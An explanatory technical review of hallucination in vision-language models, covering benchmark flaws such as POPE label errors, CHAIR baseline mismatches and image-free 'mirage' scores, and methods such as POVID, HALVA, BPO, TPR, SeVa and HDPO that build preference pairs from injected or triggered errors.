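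The ranking of models changed considerably when Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and retested 17 open models. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, while the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The smaller model had answered "yes" to 54% of the original questions and the larger to 44%. Most of the wrong labels were "yes" where the correct answer was "no", so the original test had marked some of the larger model's correct answers as wrong.

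The shifts were so large partly because the scores are close together. All 17 models had an F1 between 85.7 and 90.1 on the original labels. Better labels do little to spread the scores out. Many of the models already answer correctly for more than 90% of the present objects and more than 90% of the absent ones.

CHAIR inherits some of the same mistakes. If COCO lists parsley as broccoli, a caption that wrongly mentions broccoli counts as correct. If the annotators overlooked a person behind a window, mentioning that person counts as a hallucination unless a reference caption also mentions them.

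### Two baselines for one model

Scores for the same model can differ widely between papers. The table shows scores from three papers for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, before any preference training. POVID is Zhou and colleagues' training method. HDPO comes from *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2024).

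| Score of LLaVA-1.5-7B | POVID paper | HDPO paper | AMBER paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR per caption | 66.8% | 51.2% | – |
| CHAIR per object | 12.7% | 14.2% | – |
| POPE | 85.9 | 86.1 | – |
| AMBER: CHAIR | – | 7.6% | 7.8% |
| AMBER: Cover | – | 51.8% | 51.0% |
| AMBER: Hal | – | 35.1% | 36.4% |

The POPE and AMBER scores are nearly the same across papers because those tests fix the images and the prompt. CHAIR defines only how to count hallucinations, so researchers choose the images, prompt and token limit themselves. Fu and colleagues used 500 random COCO photographs, the prompt "Please describe this image in detail." and a limit of 512 tokens. They also showed that LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR rates rise as this limit increases.

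In the first two rows, the POVID paper has a higher rate per caption than the HDPO paper but a lower rate per object. Longer captions in the POVID paper would explain this. The formula for independent errors gives about eight objects per caption for POVID and about five for HDPO, though these estimates are rough because errors tend to cluster in some captions.

Mixing the baselines can make a method look much better than it is. If a new method brought the per-caption rate down to 45%, it would improve on the first baseline by 22 percentage points but on the second by only 6. A fair comparison tests the original and trained models with the same images, prompt and token limit.

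The HDPO paper swaps the two CHAIR definitions, giving $\text{CHAIR}_s$ as the share of mentioned objects that are false and $\text{CHAIR}_i$ as the share of captions that contain a false object. Its results almost certainly follow the usual definitions, because under the printed ones more than half of the objects that LLaVA-1.5 mentions would be false, yet only 14.2% of its captions would contain a false object.

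### Benchmark scores without the images

Models can also score well on visual tests without seeing anything. Asadi and colleagues, who described the mirage effect, gave four models the questions from six widely used benchmarks and left out the images. The models were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The "mirage score" compares the two conditions:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}$$

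On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy. Single benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

These ratios need a correction for guessing. On yes-or-no questions, a coin toss is right half the time, so a model with 80% accuracy would have a mirage score of 62.5% even if the text contained no clues. But guessing doesn't explain all of the accuracy models achieve without images. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only language model, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test, it beat every frontier model and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. It had the advantage of training on questions of the same type, but a test of X-ray reading should not reward familiarity with how the questions are phrased.

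The six benchmarks measure visual understanding in general, but hallucination tests can have the same weakness. In POPE's random variant, for example, a model could beat chance without seeing the photograph by saying "yes" to common objects such as people and "no" to rare ones such as hairdryers. The popular and adversarial variants make this harder.

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean as a remedy. It runs every model in the comparison without images, removes every question that any model answers correctly, and then tests the models with images on the remaining questions. An optional step trains a text-only model on the removed questions and deletes any remaining questions it can answer. Without that step, B-Clean removed 74–77% of the questions from three benchmarks. On MicroVQA, which is about microscope images, 240 of 1,042 questions remained, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to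 15.4%. The models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks.

B-Clean also removes many good questions. MicroVQA's questions have up to five options. If all have five, at least one of three models guessing at random would answer correctly on about 49% of them, since $1 - 0.8^3 = 0.488$. The method would delete all of these, however much they depend on the image. Every model answered the remaining questions incorrectly when given only the text, which explains how GPT-5.1 could score below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues therefore warn against reading the cleaned scores as absolute measures or comparing them with the scores of models that were not part of the cleaning.

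### Automated search for failures

A fixed set of questions also loses its value once models have learned to answer them. Zhou, Song and colleagues, writing in August 2026, therefore borrow fuzzing from software testing, where a program feeds altered inputs to another program until it fails. Their system starts from 2,170 questions with images. It alters the prompt by adding irrelevant text, adding multiple constraints or citing a false authority, and it can also add distracting backgrounds or degraded copies to the image. These alterations should leave the correct answer unchanged. The system checks the models' answers for hallucinations and uses the results to choose the next alterations, either with simple rules or with reinforcement learning.

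Under this treatment, GPT-5.2's general hallucination rate rose from 28.2% to 34.2%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 29.8% to 36.5%. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, correctly answered that an image contained no car, but its output treated a car as present after the system changed the image's style and the prompt. Because the search favours inputs that cause errors, the higher rates do not predict how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use. Longer prompts alone may also explain part of the rise, since the average prompt became about 17 times as long.

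The same study reports rates for commercial models on the unaltered questions. The first column of rates also includes failures outside this report's definition of hallucination, such as outdated facts and not refusing a request.

| Model | All questions | Existence of objects | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.0% | 14.0% | 21.1% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.7% | 14.5% | 23.3% | 28.5% |
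| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.8% | 23.0% | 26.5% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 22.0% | 26.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.8% | 9.5% | 27.8% | 27.0% |

GPT-5.2's overall hallucination rate is half a point lower here than its starting rate in the fuzzing experiment, and the paper does not explain the difference. The newer version of each commercial model did about as well as the older one, and a small open model had the lowest hallucination rate for absent objects. Gemini's higher rates may partly reflect its longer answers. When Zhou, Song and colleagues checked individual claims instead, Gemini did not hallucinate substantially more than GPT.

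OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash still often failed to detect the missing parts in the edited photographs described earlier.

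## Writing false details into a correct answer

One way to make a dispreferred answer is to have a model or a person change some details of a correct answer so that they no longer match the image. The altered answer now contains an injected hallucination, and the original becomes the preferred answer in the pair. Nobody has to rank the two, because the researchers already know which one was altered.

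In the first stage of POVID, Zhou and colleagues drew 17,000 random examples from LLaVA's instruction data and kept the original answers as preferred responses. GPT-4V, given both the image and the text, then rewrote each answer with errors in it. This stage alone cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a false object from 66.8% to 39.6%. A second stage uses noisy images.

### The rewriting prompts

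For captions, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4V for a "highly confusing" version that keeps the main meaning of the original but is wrong for the image. They suggested three groups of errors:

- objects that tend to appear in such scenes but are not in this image,
- wrong numbers of things or wrong relations between them, and
- wrong attributes, such as colour.

GPT-4V could choose freely among these. The prompt did not limit the number of changes, and it did not require GPT-4V to keep the original length or mark its changes.

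GPT-4V gets a separate prompt for questions. It replaces a short answer with a false one, such as a wrong number. If the question needs reasoning, GPT-4V first rewrites the original answer as a reason and a result, then writes a second version with errors in the reason. It changes the result only if the false reason leads to a different one. For the shop photograph, where the kettle costs $20 and the toaster $30, a dispreferred answer could be "The kettle is cheaper because it costs only $10." The result is still correct, so the pair targets the misread price tag. For reasoning questions, the preferred answer is also GPT-4V's rewording, so it could contain mistakes too.

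### Two men in a boat

The paper's example caption describes two men in a small boat with a television on board. The table lists GPT-4V's changes to the caption and the labels Zhou and colleagues give them.

| Preferred answer | Dispreferred answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| No fishing poles | The men have fishing poles | Hallucinatory entity |
| One man is standing | He is sitting | Entity attributes |
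| He is not fishing | He is fishing with his pole | Hallucinatory entity |
| The man in a headscarf is watching television | Both men are watching it | Logical relationship |
| The television adds to their "leisurely activity" | The poles and the television add to their "relaxing day on the water" | None |

The fishing poles are a typical co-occurrence error, since people often fish from small boats. The dispreferred answer keeps 80 of the preferred answer's 89 words in the same order, including the first 12 words and a whole sentence about other boats in the background.

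DPO affects the two passages the responses share differently. Its gradients on the first 12 words cancel exactly, but those on the later sentence do not, because the text before it differs. Training raises that sentence's probability after the true description and lowers it after the false one.

The pair also differs in ways that have little to do with errors. The dispreferred answer has 107 words, 18 more than the preferred one, and omits a correct detail, the headscarf. If many pairs differ in length this way, the model could lower its loss partly by writing shorter answers.

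### Whether the preferred answer has to be correct

Many other methods take both answers from a model and rank them, so both may be wrong. Zhou and colleagues argue that the model may not learn what the image shows from such a comparison. Suppose one answer about the shop is "There is a red toaster" and the other is "There are two microwaves". A judge might reasonably prefer the first, since the shop does have a toaster. DPO would then make "red" more probable, although the toaster is white.

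*Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization* (Pi, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives a second reason. Even people choose unreliably between two answers of similar quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they choose the worse answer 38% of the time if the rewards differ by 0.5, but only 2% of the time if the rewards differ by 4. A deliberately damaged answer should be clearly worse than the original, so the preference between them should be more reliable.

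These are good reasons to want a correct preferred answer, but one does not seem to be necessary. He, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Reward Gap Optimization for Mitigating VLM Hallucinations*, trained LLaVA-1.5 on 8,000 pairs of its own answers, either of which could contain errors. When a larger model ranked whole answers, 25.5% of the trained model's descriptions on Object HalBench contained a false object, compared with 53.6% before training. When the ranking used a separate score for each claim in an answer, the figure fell to 9.7%. The more reliable ranking evidently made up for much of the error in the preferred answers.

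Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, compared finished methods on the same test and reported hallucination figures of 31.6% for POVID and 8.6% for RLAIF-V, which also ranks the model's own answers. The two methods differ in much more than the preferred answer. RLAIF-V did worse on CV-Bench, a general visual test, with an accuracy of 42.4%, compared with 61.9% for the original model and 62.6% for POVID. The hallucination figures are also uncertain, as He and colleagues report 48.1% for POVID on the same hallucination benchmark.

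### Errors in the reference answers

POVID's preferred answers are not reliably correct either. They come from LLaVA's instruction data, which GPT-4 wrote without seeing the images. Yu, Li and colleagues (2023) checked this data in *HalluciDoctor* and found an absent object in 28.1% of sentences, a wrong relation in 36.0% and a wrong attribute in 33.7%. One description has people flying kites when they are actually sitting and watching.

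These rates are rough because they come from automatic tools, which can miss small objects and misjudge relations. An object detector checked for the objects, and another model scored relations and attributes by how well the text matched the image. Even if half of the flagged sentences were correct, though, a description of several sentences would often contain an error.

Injection therefore ensures that one answer is worse, but not that the other is correct. If the original mentions traffic lights that aren't there and GPT-4V leaves them in, both answers contain the error and the pair does little to discourage it. If GPT-4V removes the traffic lights while adding errors elsewhere, the pair is harmful, because training then favours the answer that mentions them.

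One could clean the data first. Yu, Li and colleagues had ChatGPT turn each object, attribute and relation in a text into a question, which three VLMs answered from the image. If their answers agreed too little with the text, ChatGPT deleted the detail. The share of sentences with an absent object fell to 8.3%, but wrong relations remained in 20.7% and wrong attributes in 17.1%. The average text also shrank from 96 to 88 words, so ChatGPT may have deleted some true details too.

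### How plausible the errors are

Inserting an error that the model would never make gives training little to correct. Objects that often appear together with those in the picture are a sensible choice, since Li and colleagues found that VLMs tend to hallucinate them, as well as objects that are common in COCO.

But a model that invents false objects may choose different ones from those a VLM hallucinates. *Prescribing the Right Remedy* (Hu, Tu and Sang, 2024) examined LRV-Instruction, a training dataset in which GPT-4 made up questions about absent objects, such as a giraffe in an indoor scene. On images from this dataset, the paper compared GPT-4's 20 most frequent absent objects with the 20 objects that each of two VLMs hallucinated most often. GPT-4's list shared 40% of its objects with MiniGPT-4's list and only 20% with mPLUG-Owl's.

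This is weaker evidence against GPT-4 than it seems, because the two VLMs also differed from each other. Their lists overlapped by 45% on 2,000 COCO photographs, so GPT-4 predicted MiniGPT-4's errors almost as well as another VLM. POVID's errors may also be more plausible than those in LRV-Instruction, since GPT-4V saw each image and Zhou and colleagues suggested typical objects. Hu and colleagues' results mainly suggest that no single set of invented errors will suit every model.

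### Three other ways to write the errors

*Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-Augmented Phrase-Level Alignment* (Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2025) presents HALVA, which replaces single phrases in a correct answer with false ones. BPO, by Pi and colleagues, has the language model inside the VLM write the errors. TPR, by He and colleagues, recombines facts from the VLM's own answers.

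| Method | What changes | Source of the false details | Match between the two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | Any details | GPT-4V, with the image | Mostly the same wording, though the length can differ |
| HALVA | Single phrases, one for one | Lists of things that occur together, or a language model | Same sentence structure and nearly the same length |
| BPO | Any details | The VLM's language model, without the image | Similar content, but the length can differ a lot |
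| TPR | Single facts, in both answers | The VLM's own alternative answers | Ranges from nearly identical to fully reworded |

For HALVA, Gemini Vision Pro, an early Google VLM, wrote the correct answers from photographs and their annotations. In one example, the false answer changes a skateboarder in a white shirt at a skate park into a rollerblader in a black dress at a roller rink. The 21,500 pairs of correct and false answers also include 1,500 yes-or-no questions, for which Sarkar and colleagues reversed the correct answer.

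HALVA's false answers have an average of eight changed phrases in 49 words, or about one every six words. In RLHF-V, annotators made about one correction per 24 words in a VLM's ordinary answers. The false answers therefore often describe a different scene, while a real hallucination is usually a wrong detail in a mostly correct text.

The one-for-one replacement makes a more targeted loss possible. Let $p_i^c$ be the model's probability for the $i$-th correct phrase and $p_i^h$ its probability for the false phrase in the same place. Each depends on the image, the question and the words before the phrase in its own answer. For $N$ changed phrases, the loss is

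$$\mathcal{L}_a = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{p_i^c}{p_i^c + p_i^h}$$

Suppose the correct answer is "A young man in a white shirt" and the altered answer is "A young woman in a black dress". If the model gives "man" a probability of 0.6 and "woman" 0.3, the first term of the loss is $-\log(0.6/0.9)$, or about 0.41. With 0.2 for "white shirt" and 0.05 for "black dress", the second term is about 0.22. The loss is the average of the two terms, about 0.31. The shared words contribute nothing, whereas DPO adds up the log-ratios of all words in both answers. Earlier errors still have some influence, because the probability of "black dress" is conditioned on "woman".

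A second term, with weight $\alpha$, penalises the model for moving away from the reference model's token probabilities. Sarkar and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.4$ for the smaller LLaVA-1.5. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the model kept repeating a phrase about a pink house in one caption. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image fell from 7.8% to 6.6% on AMBER. Coverage rose from 51% to 53%, so this small reduction in hallucination did not come from saying less.

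**BPO.** Pi and colleagues gave Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5, a question and a correct answer. They told it to pretend that it could see the image and to add objects or change attributes while keeping the answer "common in reality". In one example in the prompt, a black apple becomes yellow. Changes like this move the answer towards the language prior, the tendency that Pi and colleagues want to train away.

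Vicuna's inability to see the image is also a weakness. If a correct caption of the shop leaves out the sign and Vicuna adds one, the answer meant to be worse is true and more complete. GPT-4V can at least check the image before it adds something. The examples in BPO's prompt also don't encourage answers that closely match the originals. One turns a 24-word description into a 16-word one in which a woman runs towards a car on a street without cars.

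BPO's preferred answers come in roughly equal parts from LLaVA's instruction data, GPT-4V's captions and a dataset on text-heavy images. Training on these answers, the written errors and a second set of dispreferred answers from distorted images raised the smaller LLaVA-1.5's score on MM-Vet, a general test, from 31.7 to 36.8. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone reached only 33.3, so the dispreferred answers accounted for some of the gain. Pi and colleagues did not report how much of the gain came from the written errors.

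**TPR.** This method has no reference answer and builds both halves of the pair from the model's own statements:

1. LLaVA-1.5 writes ten answers about an image and splits them into single facts.
2. It groups facts on the same topic, such as the time on a clock. A comparison with the image keeps facts about different things apart.
3. It turns each fact into a question, such as "What time is on the Big Ben?", and answers it again to get more alternatives.
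4. A larger VLM says whether each alternative is true. The score is its probability for "yes" minus its probability for "no".
5. LLaVA-1.5 rewrites one of its ten answers twice, once with the highest-scoring facts and once with the lowest-scoring ones.

The preferred answer is therefore only as correct as the larger model's scores. For the last step, the rewriting, He and colleagues told LLaVA-1.5 to change as little as possible, keep the style and follow the given facts even if they contradict the image. With this rewriting, 5.9% of the trained model's descriptions on Object HalBench contained a false object, compared with 35.5% when He and colleagues inserted the facts directly, which can make the text awkward.

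Even so, the two answers do not always match closely. In an example with two pizzas on a table, the preferred answer has 84 words and the dispreferred one has 107, with almost entirely different wording. A variant of TPR uses less obvious errors later in training, and its pairs are closer. In one of them, the dispreferred answer is LLaVA-1.5's original description of a crowd, unchanged, and the preferred answer is the same text without the eleven words about people holding umbrellas. LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated the umbrellas in its sampled description, and the rewriting removed them rather than adding an error.

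## Making the model hallucinate on purpose

Researchers can also obtain dispreferred answers by provoking errors in the model they are training. They weaken the image, make the model write for longer than usual, or put false statements in the prompt. The resulting errors, called triggered hallucinations, come from the model's own tendencies, which someone writing false details into a correct answer would have to guess. Each trigger is based on a theory about why models hallucinate, and some of these theories are better supported than others.

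### Weak visual evidence and learned associations

A model may name an object that isn't in the image because its image encoder misses too much detail. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (Dai, Liu et al., 2022) tested this by connecting different encoders to the same text generator. When the encoder divided COCO photographs into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, 17.9% of the captions included an object that wasn't there, compared with 14.7% for patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The two encoders are almost the same size, so the smaller patches are the most likely reason for the difference. The rate also fell, from 46.8% to 42.3%, on photographs of things that the training captions didn't cover.

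If the image gives too little information, something else has to determine the next word. To study this, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the text alone, then checked which agreed more with a captioning model's errors. One false caption reads "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork". The image-only model's top predictions were a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the text-only model's first choice after "broccoli and a" was "fork". The fork therefore seems to come from learned associations.

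They also removed parts of a captioning model one at a time. Without the feature maps that record what is where in the image, the share of captions with a false object rose from 14.2% to 25.7%. The variants that hallucinated more made errors closer to the text-only model's predictions, while those that hallucinated less made errors closer to the image-only model's. This is only moderate evidence because it comes from five variants of one small model. But the same model also hallucinated more when test photographs combined objects that never appeared together in its training captions, which is what we would expect if it relied on familiar combinations.

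Many of the errors followed recognisable patterns. The words "sitting" and "top" often came before a mention of a dining table that was not in the image, and the model tended to mention non-existent laptops when describing photographs of cats.

### POVID's noisy images

The second stage of POVID uses these habits. Zhou and colleagues add noise to the image so that the model relies more on the text and on associations from its training. After $k$ steps of noise, the image $m$ becomes

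$$m_k = \sqrt{\bar{\xi}_k}\, m + \sqrt{1-\bar{\xi}_k}\;\epsilon, \qquad \bar{\xi}_k = \prod_{i=0}^{k} \xi_i$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise from a normal distribution, and each $\xi_i$ lies between 0 and 1, so $\bar{\xi}_k$ shrinks with every step. When $\bar{\xi}_k$ is 0.75, the image has a weight of 0.87 and the noise 0.5, and when it is 0.25, the weights swap. In the formula in the paper's appendix, $\xi$ never exceeds 0.005. Values that small would erase the image almost immediately, so the formula presumably describes $1-\xi$.

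In the paper's example, the model is given a photograph of a knife and a plate and has to continue the phrase "there are a knife and". With the clear image, "plate" is the most probable next word. With moderate noise, "fork" becomes more probable than "plate", probably because knives and forks often appear together in the training data. With still more noise, the most probable word is "pixel". This describes the noise, which is in the model's input, so it no longer reveals which objects the model associates with each other. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the noise low enough that people can still easily recognise the image, and they use 500 noise steps.

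The model does not write the dispreferred answer freely. For each position $i$, the software takes the word that is most probable given the noisy image and the *preferred* answer up to that point:

$$y_{\text{noise},i} = \arg\max_{v}\; \pi_\theta(v \mid x, m_k, y_{w,<i})$$

Suppose the preferred answer is "There are a knife and a plate on the table." The model might choose "fork" instead of "plate", but it then chooses the next word as if it had written "plate". One error therefore can't lead to another, and most of the dispreferred answer matches the preferred one. The two answers are also the same length, which POVID's injected errors do not guarantee.

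The method has drawbacks, though. Because the model chooses each word to follow the preferred text, not the words it chose before, the result may be ungrammatical. If the preferred answer contains "in a small boat" and the model would choose "boat" both after "a" and after "small", the dispreferred answer contains "in a boat boat". Training can also discourage good synonyms, such as when the model chooses "picture" where the preferred answer has "image".

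Zhou and colleagues generate these answers during training, because the model's habits change as it learns. The loss compares the preferred answer $y_w$ with both the injected errors $y_{\text{inj}}$ and the triggered ones $y_{\text{noise}}$. With $\rho(y; m)$ for the log-ratio of the trained model to the reference model, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{POVID}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\alpha\,\rho(y_w; m) - \beta_1\,\rho(y_{\text{inj}}; m) - \beta_2\,\rho(y_{\text{noise}}; m_k)\Big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y; m) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, m)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, m)}$$

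The numbers $\alpha$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set the weight of each answer. The last term uses the noisy image, so it lowers the probability of "fork" given that image and affects clear images only indirectly. All three terms are inside the same $\sigma$, so once the model clearly separates the preferred answer from the injected errors, the margin is large and the training signal from the triggered errors weakens too.

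### What the noise contributed

Zhou and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters on each type of dispreferred answer separately and on both.

| Dispreferred answers | CHAIR per caption | CHAIR per object | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 66.8% | 12.7% | 85.90 |
| Injected errors only | 39.6% | 6.3% | 86.04 |
| Noisy images only | 50.4% | 9.6% | 85.19 |
| Both | 31.8% | 5.4% | 86.90 |

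Noise alone lowered the per-caption rate by 16 points, and injected errors alone lowered it by 27. Using both gave the best result, a drop of 35 points, but this is less than the sum of the two, so they seem to correct some of the same errors. The combined version also trains for an extra epoch after the first stage. Without a comparison that trains on injected errors for that extra epoch, it is unclear how much of the 8-point gain over injected errors alone comes from the noise.

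Zhou and colleagues write that image distortion improved performance on all benchmarks, but it lowered the POPE score slightly, from 85.90 to 85.19. Neither this drop nor the gain with both types means much, because the paper gives the final model's POPE score as 86.90 in two places and 86.29 in another, a discrepancy almost as large as the drop.

The comparison on general benchmarks mistakenly lists the scores of LLaVA-1.5 trained on VLFeedback, another preference dataset, as those of the untrained model. This makes noise alone appear to reduce the MM-Vet score from 31.2 to 30.7. The untrained model's score is 30.5 elsewhere in the paper, so noise made almost no difference. The error does not affect the CHAIR and POPE figures in the table above.

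### Other ways to alter the image

*Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduces SeVa, a method that needs no reference answers. The model answers each question twice, once with the original image and once with an altered copy. The first answer becomes the preferred response and the second the dispreferred one. Zhu and colleagues discard the pair if the two answers are identical, which removed about half of their 16,000 questions.

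They tried six alterations on the smaller LLaVA-1.5. The table shows the results on MM-Vet and POPE.

| Alteration | MM-Vet | POPE |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 30.5 | 85.9 |
| Random mirroring | 33.7 | 86.7 |
| Random cropping and resizing | 33.8 | 86.8 |
| Automatically chosen mix of changes | 35.0 | 86.5 |
| Weak noise | 37.2 | 86.7 |
| Mix of cropping, colour changes and similar steps | 37.0 | 86.6 |
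| Strong noise | 34.6 | 86.6 |

On MM-Vet, medium alterations worked best. A separate test of noise levels gave the best results at roughly 500 to 800 steps. Zhu and colleagues conclude that wrong answers are most useful when they are hard to tell from right ones. This fits POVID's "pixel" example, since a model with a ruined image makes errors it would never make otherwise. On POPE, however, scores vary by at most 0.3 points across alterations, so the evidence for an ideal strength comes from a general test and not from a hallucination test.

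Another comparison weakens the case that triggered errors reduced hallucination here. Zhu and colleagues also continued ordinary supervised training on 102,000 examples from the same two sources, which contain questions about text in photographs and about book covers. This raised the POPE score to 86.7, the same as SeVa's, so the gain doesn't depend on using wrong answers. However, supervised training reached only 32.5 on MM-Vet, and SeVa has the advantage of needing far fewer questions and no reference answers.

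SeVa does not check whether its preferred answers are correct. If the model misreads the original image but reads the altered one correctly, training favours the error. With cropping, the dispreferred answer may accurately describe what is left of the image and only omit what was cut off. SeVa models write longer answers on two tests, and the extra detail isn't always right. The paper presents one answer about a film still as an improvement because it identifies *Casablanca* and its characters, but the answer credits Sydney Greenstreet with the role of Victor Laszlo, which Paul Henreid played.

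Pi and colleagues add noise to the vectors from the image encoder instead of to the pixels. In an example with a bear, the probability of "bear" falls as the noise increases, while "person", "man", "people" and "woman" become more likely and eventually overtake it. These words are common in text, so the model seems to rely on its language prior.

Unlike most of this research, BPO tests whether the alteration is needed. Pi and colleagues trained one model with dispreferred answers generated from noisy image vectors and another with the original model's ordinary answers as the dispreferred ones. Both used the same kind of preferred answers, taken from existing datasets. The first scored 34.3 on MM-Vet and the second 32.4, compared with 31.7 before training. Provoking the errors therefore helped, but the difference of 1.9 points is small, given that the original model's score varies by more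 than a point between papers.

### Keeping the least-attended parts of the image

HDPO is a method with three triggers, one for each of three supposed causes of hallucination. For the first cause, weak visual ability, Fu and colleagues remove the parts of the image that the model uses most. They rely on attention, the weights with which a language model combines information from earlier tokens. The score of an image token $v$ is the average weight it receives from the latest token across the $h$ attention heads of an early layer:

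$$s(v) = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{j=1}^{h} A^{(j)}_{\text{last},\,v}$$

The model then writes its answer using only the 500 image tokens with the lowest scores. This removes 76 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens, the ones with the most influence at that layer. The remaining patches may show mostly background, so the model has to guess what else is in the image. The preferred answers are detailed captions, mostly written by GPT-4V. Fu and colleagues had these captions shortened to the length of the dispreferred answers so that the model could not just learn to prefer longer text.

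They compared this trigger directly with noise, training LLaVA-1.5 on 6,000 images with each.

| Training | CHAIR per caption | CHAIR per object | AMBER: Hal | AMBER: Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% | 14.2% | 35.1% | 51.8% |
| Noisy image, 800 steps | 62.8% | 18.4% | 47.5% | 58.7% |
| Least-attended tokens | 48.2% | 13.7% | 32.0% | 57.3% |

The model trained with noise hallucinated more than it did before training. It also mentioned more of the objects in the images, but writing more probably doesn't explain the increase in hallucination. The model trained with least-attended tokens covered almost as many objects and hallucinated slightly less than the untrained model.

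This seems to contradict POVID, where noise alone cut the per-caption rate by 16 points. But the methods differ. POVID uses 500 steps instead of 800, selects each wrong word after correct text, and updates the errors as the model learns. Its preferred answers also come from a different dataset. Any of these differences could explain the discrepancy, and no experiment separates them. Together, the two results show that adding noise to an image is not a reliable method on its own.

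### Long descriptions

Errors tend to come late in a description. Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, found this in M-HalDetect's human-labelled descriptions. In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues found that false objects appeared at the sixth word on average in one-sentence captions of about nine words.

One possible reason is that errors lead to further errors. For example, a model that wrongly mentions a cat might then wrongly mention a chair. Rohrbach and colleagues compared a captioning model with a version that they prevented from naming absent objects. After the ordinary model named such an object, the rest of its caption differed from the other version's 47.3% of the time. Another possible reason, suggested by Sun and colleagues, is that models follow fixed patterns from their training. LLaVA-1.5 often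 starts with "This image features" and begins a later paragraph with "In addition to", even if there is little left to describe.

A third reason is that the image has less influence on later words, as described earlier. Sun and colleagues provide some evidence that the model could often have avoided the error. They had LLaVA-1.5 write 500 image descriptions, then gave it each image again and asked whether the objects it had mentioned were there. It answered no for about 10% of the objects, and three object detection tools tended not to detect them either. The model therefore seems to have had the relevant information but not used it while writing, though a yes-or-no question may also make it more likely to answer no.

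Length alone does not explain hallucination. Rohrbach and colleagues found no obvious link between a model's average caption length and its hallucination rate, which suggests that differences between models can matter more than differences in length. Their captions were all short, so the finding doesn't rule out an effect in descriptions of several paragraphs.

For HDPO's second trigger, Fu and colleagues take 6,000 captions of over 300 tokens each and delete the last two sentences. LLaVA-1.5 continues the text, and they repeat this until it has written three continuations. Because the model tends to finish quickly with little new information, they add a phrase such as "In addition" or "It should also be noted that" before it continues, along with an instruction to cover colours, shapes, actions, emotions and more. The original caption is the preferred answer.

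The two answers are identical up to the cut, so training acts only on the ending, where errors are most common. But Fu and colleagues do not check whether the model's continuation is false, and some of it may be true. The added phrases also appear only in the dispreferred endings, unless the original caption uses them, so the model could lower its loss by learning to avoid "In addition" and stop sooner.

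Training on all three kinds of HDPO data reduced the share of descriptions with a false object from 45.1% to 21.4% on AMBER when the model was asked for 800-word descriptions. Coverage barely changed, from 54.4% to 54.7%, so the model did not improve by describing less.

### False statements in the prompt

The third supposed cause is a conflict between the image and the text. Earlier sections described models that kept to their own text after a new image contradicted it. A false statement from the user can have a similar effect. Fu and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 describe 200 images from AMBER, asked GPT-4o mini to change details in each description, and put the altered description before a request to describe the image. With these misleading prompts, 85.1% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions contained a false object, compared with 35.1% on all of AMBER with ordinary prompts.

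They create training data in much the same way. GPT-4o mini changes the number, type, position, colour or behaviour of things in a correct caption, and the false caption goes before the question. LLaVA-1.5's answer becomes the dispreferred response, and the original caption is the preferred one. For the shop photograph, the prompt might begin "A man is holding a red toaster", and the model might repeat this in its description. The misleading text stays in the prompt during training, so the model learns to describe the image correctly despite it.

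This could teach a model to distrust any description in a prompt, including true ones. A user may well provide information that the image cannot, such as a person's name or what happened just before the photograph. The evaluation covers only false statements, so it does not show whether the model still uses true ones.

### What HDPO's triggers achieve together

Fu and colleagues trained the smaller LLaVA-1.5 on about 22,000 pairs from all three triggers. CHAIR's per-caption rate fell from 51.2% to 16.6%, and its per-object rate from 14.2% to 5.1%. On AMBER, the share of descriptions with a false object fell from 35.1% to 15.8%, while coverage dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 50.2%. Results for the larger LLaVA-1.5 were similar, with the per-caption rate falling from 48.0% to 15.4%. When SeVa was tested in the same way on the smaller model, the per-caption rate was 54.6%, slightly worse than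 the original 51.2%. Fu and colleagues attribute this to SeVa's training data, which consist mainly of short questions.

An ablation removed one type of data at a time to show what each trigger contributes. The table starts with the untrained model and adds the types back. The F1 score is for AMBER's yes-or-no questions.

| Training data | Pairs | CHAIR per caption | CHAIR per object | AMBER: F1 |
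|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 51.4% | 14.2% | 74.5 |
| False prompts | 6,000 | 51.2% | 15.1% | 78.1 |
| False prompts and long descriptions | 12,000 | 28.4% | 7.5% | 78.9 |
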